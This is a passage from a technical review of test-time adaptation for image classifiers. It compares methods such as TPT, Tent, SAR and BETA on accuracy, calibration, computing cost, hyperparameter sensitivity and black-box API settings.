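|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp, ResNet-50 | 56.20% | 57.12% | 0.92 | 1.96 |
| MaPLe, ViT-B/16 | 64.63% | 65.29% | 0.66 | 1.14 |
| TeCoA, ResNet-50 | 36.23% | 35.96% | −0.27 | 1.96 |

Sheng and colleagues conclude that adaptation combines poorly with this kind of training, and suggest that CoOp leaves little room for further improvement. But Jiang and colleagues later found that TPT still helped a CoOp version of the ViT-B/16. It added 3.01 points on the ImageNet sets and 1.51 on the specialized ones, compared with 3.25 and 1.17 for plain CLIP. On the ImageNet sets, TPT removed about 8% of the errors in both cases, even though CoOp had raised the starting accuracy from 59.12% to 62.20%.

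The TeCoA result is weak evidence about strong models. Adversarial training had cut the model's accuracy on these datasets by almost 20 points, so TPT started from poor predictions. Improvement was still possible, since ECALP, which spreads predictions between similar test images without changing the model, raised accuracy to 41.19%.

### Confidence after adaptation

Sheng and colleagues used expected calibration error to measure calibration before and after adaptation. They sorted predictions into 20 bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. A lower error means better calibration. All these results are for CLIP's ResNet-50.

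| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet and variants, average | Specialized datasets, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 1.97% | 6.07% | 5.70% |
| TPT | 11.34% | 16.44% | 11.30% |
| C-TPT | 6.81% | 12.01% | 6.61% |
| TPS | 28.60% | 36.50% | 21.16% |
| ECALP | 39.27% | 52.95% | 32.21% |

On ImageNet, CLIP's confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy before adaptation. TPT raised accuracy by 2.6 points but calibration error by 9.4. TPS, which worked well on SigLIP, was far worse calibrated than TPT. Sheng and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to overconfidence.

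ECALP doesn't minimize entropy but had the worst calibration in the table, so entropy minimization is not the only cause of poor calibration. C-TPT adds a term to TPT's loss that keeps the caption vectors spread out, which prevented most of the damage to calibration on the specialized datasets. It also lost part of TPT's accuracy gain there, reaching 57.37% instead of 57.80%.

Adapted models were also slightly worse at detecting images that belonged to none of the listed classes. Sheng and colleagues removed half the classes from each specialized dataset's list and checked whether CLIP was less confident on images from the missing classes. Their score was the chance that CLIP was more confident on an image from a listed class than on one from a missing class, so random guessing would give 50%. TPT lowered the score from 66.2% to 64.6%, and all seven single-image methods they tested lowered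 it.

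## Costs and risks when the model is already strong

A collapse costs a strong model more than a weak one because the strong model has more accuracy to lose. Suppose adaptation adds g percentage points when it works and removes L points when the model collapses. It then raises average accuracy only if the probability of a collapse is below

g / (g + L)

If adaptation could either raise a model's accuracy from 20% to 40% or collapse it to zero, it improves expected accuracy only when the chance of collapse is below 50%. For a model with 90% accuracy that could gain 2 points or lose all 90, the chance must be below about 2%. A small gain therefore justifies adaptation only if collapses are very rare or the operator can catch them early, and if adaptation adds little computation. An operator who relies on confidence scores also has to consider any loss of calibration, like the one TPT caused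 in CLIP.

### Computing time and memory

Niu and colleagues timed several methods on a single V100, an older data-center GPU. Each method adapted a group-normalized ResNet-50 to 50,000 images with Gaussian noise.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 50,000 | 50,000 | 110 seconds |
| EATA | 50,000 | 26,196 | 114 seconds |
| SAR | 62,710 | 25,420 | 115 seconds |
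| SAR2 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 226 seconds |
| MEMO | 3,250,000 | 3,200,000 | 15.6 hours |

Tent took about 2 milliseconds per image, and MEMO took more than a second. EATA and SAR learned from only some of the images but were no faster than Tent, probably because the GPU still processes each batch as a whole. SAR's added stability therefore took almost no extra time in this test, while SAR2's doubled the time.

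Niu and colleagues did not time prediction without adaptation, but adapting with Tent should roughly double the computation per image. Tent freezes the convolution weights, so its backward pass needs about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. The proportion is similar for small and large networks, so the added computation grows with the size of the model.

Even when a method updates less than 1% of the parameters, the device must keep intermediate results from throughout the network for the backward pass, instead of discarding them layer by layer. *BoTTA* (Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh, 2025) measured memory and processor use on two small computers, a Raspberry Pi 4B and an Nvidia Jetson Orin. On the Raspberry Pi, peak memory was 1.08 times that of the unadapted model with SHOT, which computes gradients as Tent does, and 1.05 times with T3A, which adjusts only the final classifier and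 needs no gradients. SAR used the most processor capacity.

An 8% increase is modest, although Danilowski and colleagues describe the memory use of most methods as significant. They tested fairly small networks, and a large transformer has far more intermediate results to store.

They also measured how many images adaptation needs. A phone or camera can't always adapt while predicting, so they adapted each model to a stored set of images, froze it, and then tested it on 10,000 images with the same corruption. Freezing also prevented Tent from recalibrating its statistics on each test batch.

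With 512 images or fewer, Tent did not improve a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10-C. With 8,192 images, it raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 26.9% to 46.2%, removing 26% of the errors. A small vision transformer started stronger, at about 68%, and had a larger relative gain, reaching 78.5% and making roughly 32% fewer errors. However, it improved only with more than 4,096 images.

### Choosing settings without labels

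Anyone using Tent has to choose its learning rate and number of steps without knowing which predictions are right. Zhao and colleagues varied both on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise and report that a poor choice lowered accuracy by up to 59.2% for Tent and 64.4% for SHOT.

They do not say whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. If the unadapted model was the ResNet-26 that Danilowski and colleagues took from the same benchmark, its accuracy was only 26.9%, so it could not have fallen by 59.2 points. A relative drop of 59.2% from there would leave 11%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. A drop of 59.2 points from a well-tuned run at about 70% would leave about the same. If the figure is instead a relative drop from the well-tuned run, the model would end at about 29%, close to its accuracy before adaptation, so a bad setting would only cancel the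 gain from adapting.

Part of the difficulty is that each update affects all later batches. In Zhao and colleagues' example, which uses SHOT at a small learning rate, more steps per batch raised accuracy from 69.2% to 70.9%, but still more steps lowered it to 68.4% because the model had adapted too closely to earlier batches.

Even when Zhao and colleagues used the true labels to pick the best number of steps for each batch, accuracy fell quickly after rising for the first several batches, with both Tent and SHOT. The parameters that suit one batch best can be a bad starting point for the next. Penalties that keep the parameters near their original values helped somewhat, but their own settings are just as hard to choose.

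Published defaults don't transfer reliably between backbones. Niu and colleagues used a learning rate four times as high for ViT-Base as for their ResNets. When images arrived one at a time, they divided the ViT-Base rate by 64 and the ResNet rate by 32.

Batch size also affects accuracy, because larger batches give better statistics but leave fewer updates for the same number of images. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Tent did best with batches of 128 in seven of 12 tests and slightly worse with 512. Niu and colleagues found a similar peak with a batch-normalized ResNet-50 on mixed corruptions at severity 3. Accuracy was 40.7% with batches of 64, 49.1% with 256 and 47.8% with 1,024.

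*In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) found that, for layer-normalized models, Tent's results on CIFAR-10-C changed a lot between batch sizes of 1 and 16 but much less between 16 and 128. Larger batches did not fix its poor results on Gaussian or shot noise.

Rusak and colleagues recommend choosing all settings on the four extra ImageNet-C corruptions and then keeping them fixed. This is practical because developers can make labeled corrupted images before deployment, but it works only if the real shift resembles the artificial corruptions. They also recommend testing adaptation on the most robust model available for the task, because a method that improves only weak models is of little use to practitioners.

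Niu and colleagues also gave plain Tent SAR's reset, which triggers when a running average of the entropy falls below 0.2. On sorted images at severity 5, this raised ViT-Base's accuracy from 47.3% to 52.3% and the group-normalized ResNet-50's from 22.0% to 26.1%. The ResNet-50 was still below the 30.6% it reached without adaptation. The reset comes only after the model has started to fail, so it can't correct the predictions already made.

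The threshold may also work poorly for strong models. A prediction of 0.95 for one class and 0.05 for another has an entropy just under 0.2, so a strong model could trigger the reset on easy images because its predictions are confident and correct. The reset would discard useful updates, though it would not make the model worse than the original.

### When the images stop resembling one another

Most of the favorable results assume a long stream of images with the same corruption and a balanced mix of classes. A wildlife camera that photographs the same herd for an hour violates the class-balance assumption, even if the images are uncorrupted.

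Zhao and colleagues tested online Tent on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images. On the most skewed mix of classes, it raised the error of their already accurate model from 7.8% to 76.3%, even though they had used labels to choose its settings. With a milder skew, the error rose from 6.5% to 16.2%. Recalibration alone did slightly worse in both cases (77.8% and 18.2%), so the damage came from computing statistics on unrepresentative batches.

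Models with layer normalization largely avoid this danger, but they can still collapse on mixed corruptions, as ViT-Base did. Danilowski and colleagues also found that none of their methods significantly improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C when the stored images came from several types of corruption.

Stabilized methods can be unpredictable as well. In Niu and colleagues' long run through all 15 corruptions, SAR's accuracy on fog with the group-normalized ResNet-50 averaged 38.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.2 points between runs, so the accuracy of a single deployment would be hard to predict from the average.

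### Adapting a small model or deploying a stronger one

The ImageNet-C results of Rusak and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the two options. The table lists approximate sizes and compute for these standard architectures, with compute in billions of multiply-add operations for one prediction without adaptation.

| Model | Parameters | Cost | mCE, unadapted | mCE, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
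| ResNet-50, ordinary | 26 million | 4 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 88 million | 16 | 51.7 | 40.8 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 480 million | 170 | 28.3 | 23.0 |

The adapted ResNet-50 matches the unadapted ResNeXt-101 with less than a third of the parameters, but the saving in computation is much smaller. Rusak and colleagues scored each model after adaptation, so every image went through the network at least twice, once for adaptation and once for the final prediction. A backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is about 12 billion operations per image, compared with 16 billion for the ResNeXt-101. A second epoch of adaptation would raise the total to 20 billion. Online Tent needs only about 8 billion, but its mCE was slightly worse, at 53.5.

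The ResNeXt also reaches its accuracy from the first image, whatever order the images arrive in, whereas the ResNet-50 had a separate run of 50,000 images to adapt on for each corruption and severity. The larger ResNeXt is usually the safer choice for an operator who can run either model.

Adaptation looks worse when compared with using a larger model. With its tuned setting of four epochs, the Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt needs roughly 140 billion operations per image, including the final prediction. One prediction from EfficientNet-L2 takes about as many, and that model has an mCE of 28.3 without adaptation, compared with 40.8 for the adapted ResNeXt.

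Memory may still rule out the larger network. At four bytes per parameter, EfficientNet-L2's weights alone take up about 1.9 gigabytes, compared with about 0.1 for the ResNet-50. But a developer limited to a ResNet-50 can also train it to be more robust. The version trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an mCE of 53.6 without adaptation, two points worse than the ordinary version with adaptation. It needs no extra computation per prediction, and its predictions don't depend on which other images arrive. Adaptation makes most sense when the developer can't retrain the model or fit a larger one, and when conditions stay stable long enough for the model to adapt.

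Someone already using the strongest model they can run still has to decide whether to adapt it. On ImageNet-R, adapting EfficientNet-L2 gave 38 more correct answers per thousand images but took at least twice the computation. That could be worthwhile for sorting an archive overnight but may not be when each answer has to arrive within milliseconds.

### Models that the user cannot open

Tent needs access to the model's weights and gradients, but many of the strongest models are available only through an API that takes an image and returns class probabilities. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies what a customer can still do with such an API, using a ViT-B/16 as the hidden model and testing on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The first three methods below have full access to the model and serve as references.

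| Method | Access to the model | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | Full | 59.6% | 4.1 points (9%) |
| SAR | Full | 63.6% | 8.1 points (18%) |
| ETA (EATA without its penalty on parameter changes) | Full | 65.8% | 10.3 points (23%) |
| LAME (corrects the output probabilities) | Outputs only | 54.1% | −1.4 points (−3%) |
| Averaging over altered copies | Outputs only | 55.6% | 0.1 points (0%) |
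| DDA (cleans the image with a diffusion model) | Outputs only | 56.9% | 1.4 points (3%) |
| BETA | Outputs only | 62.6% | 7.1 points (16%) |

The unadapted model scored 55.5%, far above the 29.9% that Niu and colleagues list for a ViT-Base at the same severity. This supports the suspicion that their baseline was too low, and it makes these results a better guide to what entropy minimization does for a strong vision transformer. Tent and SAR removed 26% and 35% of the errors from the weaker baseline, but only 9% and 18% from this one. The comparison is approximate because the checkpoints and settings may differ, but ETA removed 23% of the errors here, which shows that the stronger model still made plenty of correctable errors.

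Tent's average also illustrates the break-even formula. On fog, the model collapsed from 65.7% to 2.2% accuracy, a loss of 63.5 points, while on the other 14 corruptions it gained an average of 8.9 points. At those values, adaptation raises average accuracy only if fewer than about 12% of deployments collapse. Only one corruption in 15, or about 7%, led to collapse, so Tent still raised average accuracy, but by less than half of what it would have gained without the collapse.

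Most of the black-box methods achieved little. One approach learns a pattern of small pixel changes to add to every image, adjusting it by trial and error until the API's predictions become more confident. One version needed 28 API calls per image and lowered accuracy on low-contrast images from 32.6% to 4.1%, because the pattern raised the model's confidence without making its predictions correct. Cleaning each image with DDA needs no extra API calls for learning, but it took over 40 hours for 50,000 images in Niu and colleagues' timings.

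BETA, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, also learns a pattern to add to the image, but gets its gradients from a small transformer on the customer's own computer. Gradients from the small model alone are useless for this purpose, since they have almost no similarity to the hidden model's (about 0.0006). BETA therefore mixes the two models' predictions:

p_H = α p_S + (1 − α) p_B

Here p_S comes from the small model, p_B comes from the API and α is a weight between 0 and 1. BETA minimizes the entropy of the mixture, but computes gradients only through the small model. The entropy splits into three parts:

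H(p_H) = α H(p_S) + (1 − α) H(p_B) + JS(p_S, p_B)

The last term, a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two models disagree. The middle term does not affect the gradient. Lowering the total therefore makes the small model more confident while penalizing it for disagreeing with the API. BETA also filters out some images and adds a consistency term to stabilize learning.

BETA makes one API call per image. On Clarifai, a commercial image recognition service, it gained 5.2 points for about $0.40, while a trial-and-error method cost more than $100 for a similar gain. Entropy minimization can therefore help a strong model without access to its weights, if the customer can run a second model. ETA, which requires full access, gained 3.2 points more than BETA on the ViT-B/16.

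### Evidence from deployed systems

The Clarifai experiment and the tests on small computers came closest to real use, but both were experiments run by researchers. None of these studies followed an adapting model in a product over weeks or months. Field reports so far describe model errors but not attempts to fix them with adaptation. Danilowski and colleagues cite Indonesia's 2024 election, in which software misread handwritten vote counts from phone photographs, partly because of camera quality and lighting. None of the studies tested whether adaptation would have prevented such errors.

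A field test would show whether adaptation corrects more mistakes than it introduces. It would run a frozen copy of the model beside the adapting one and have people label a sample of a few hundred images on which the two disagree.
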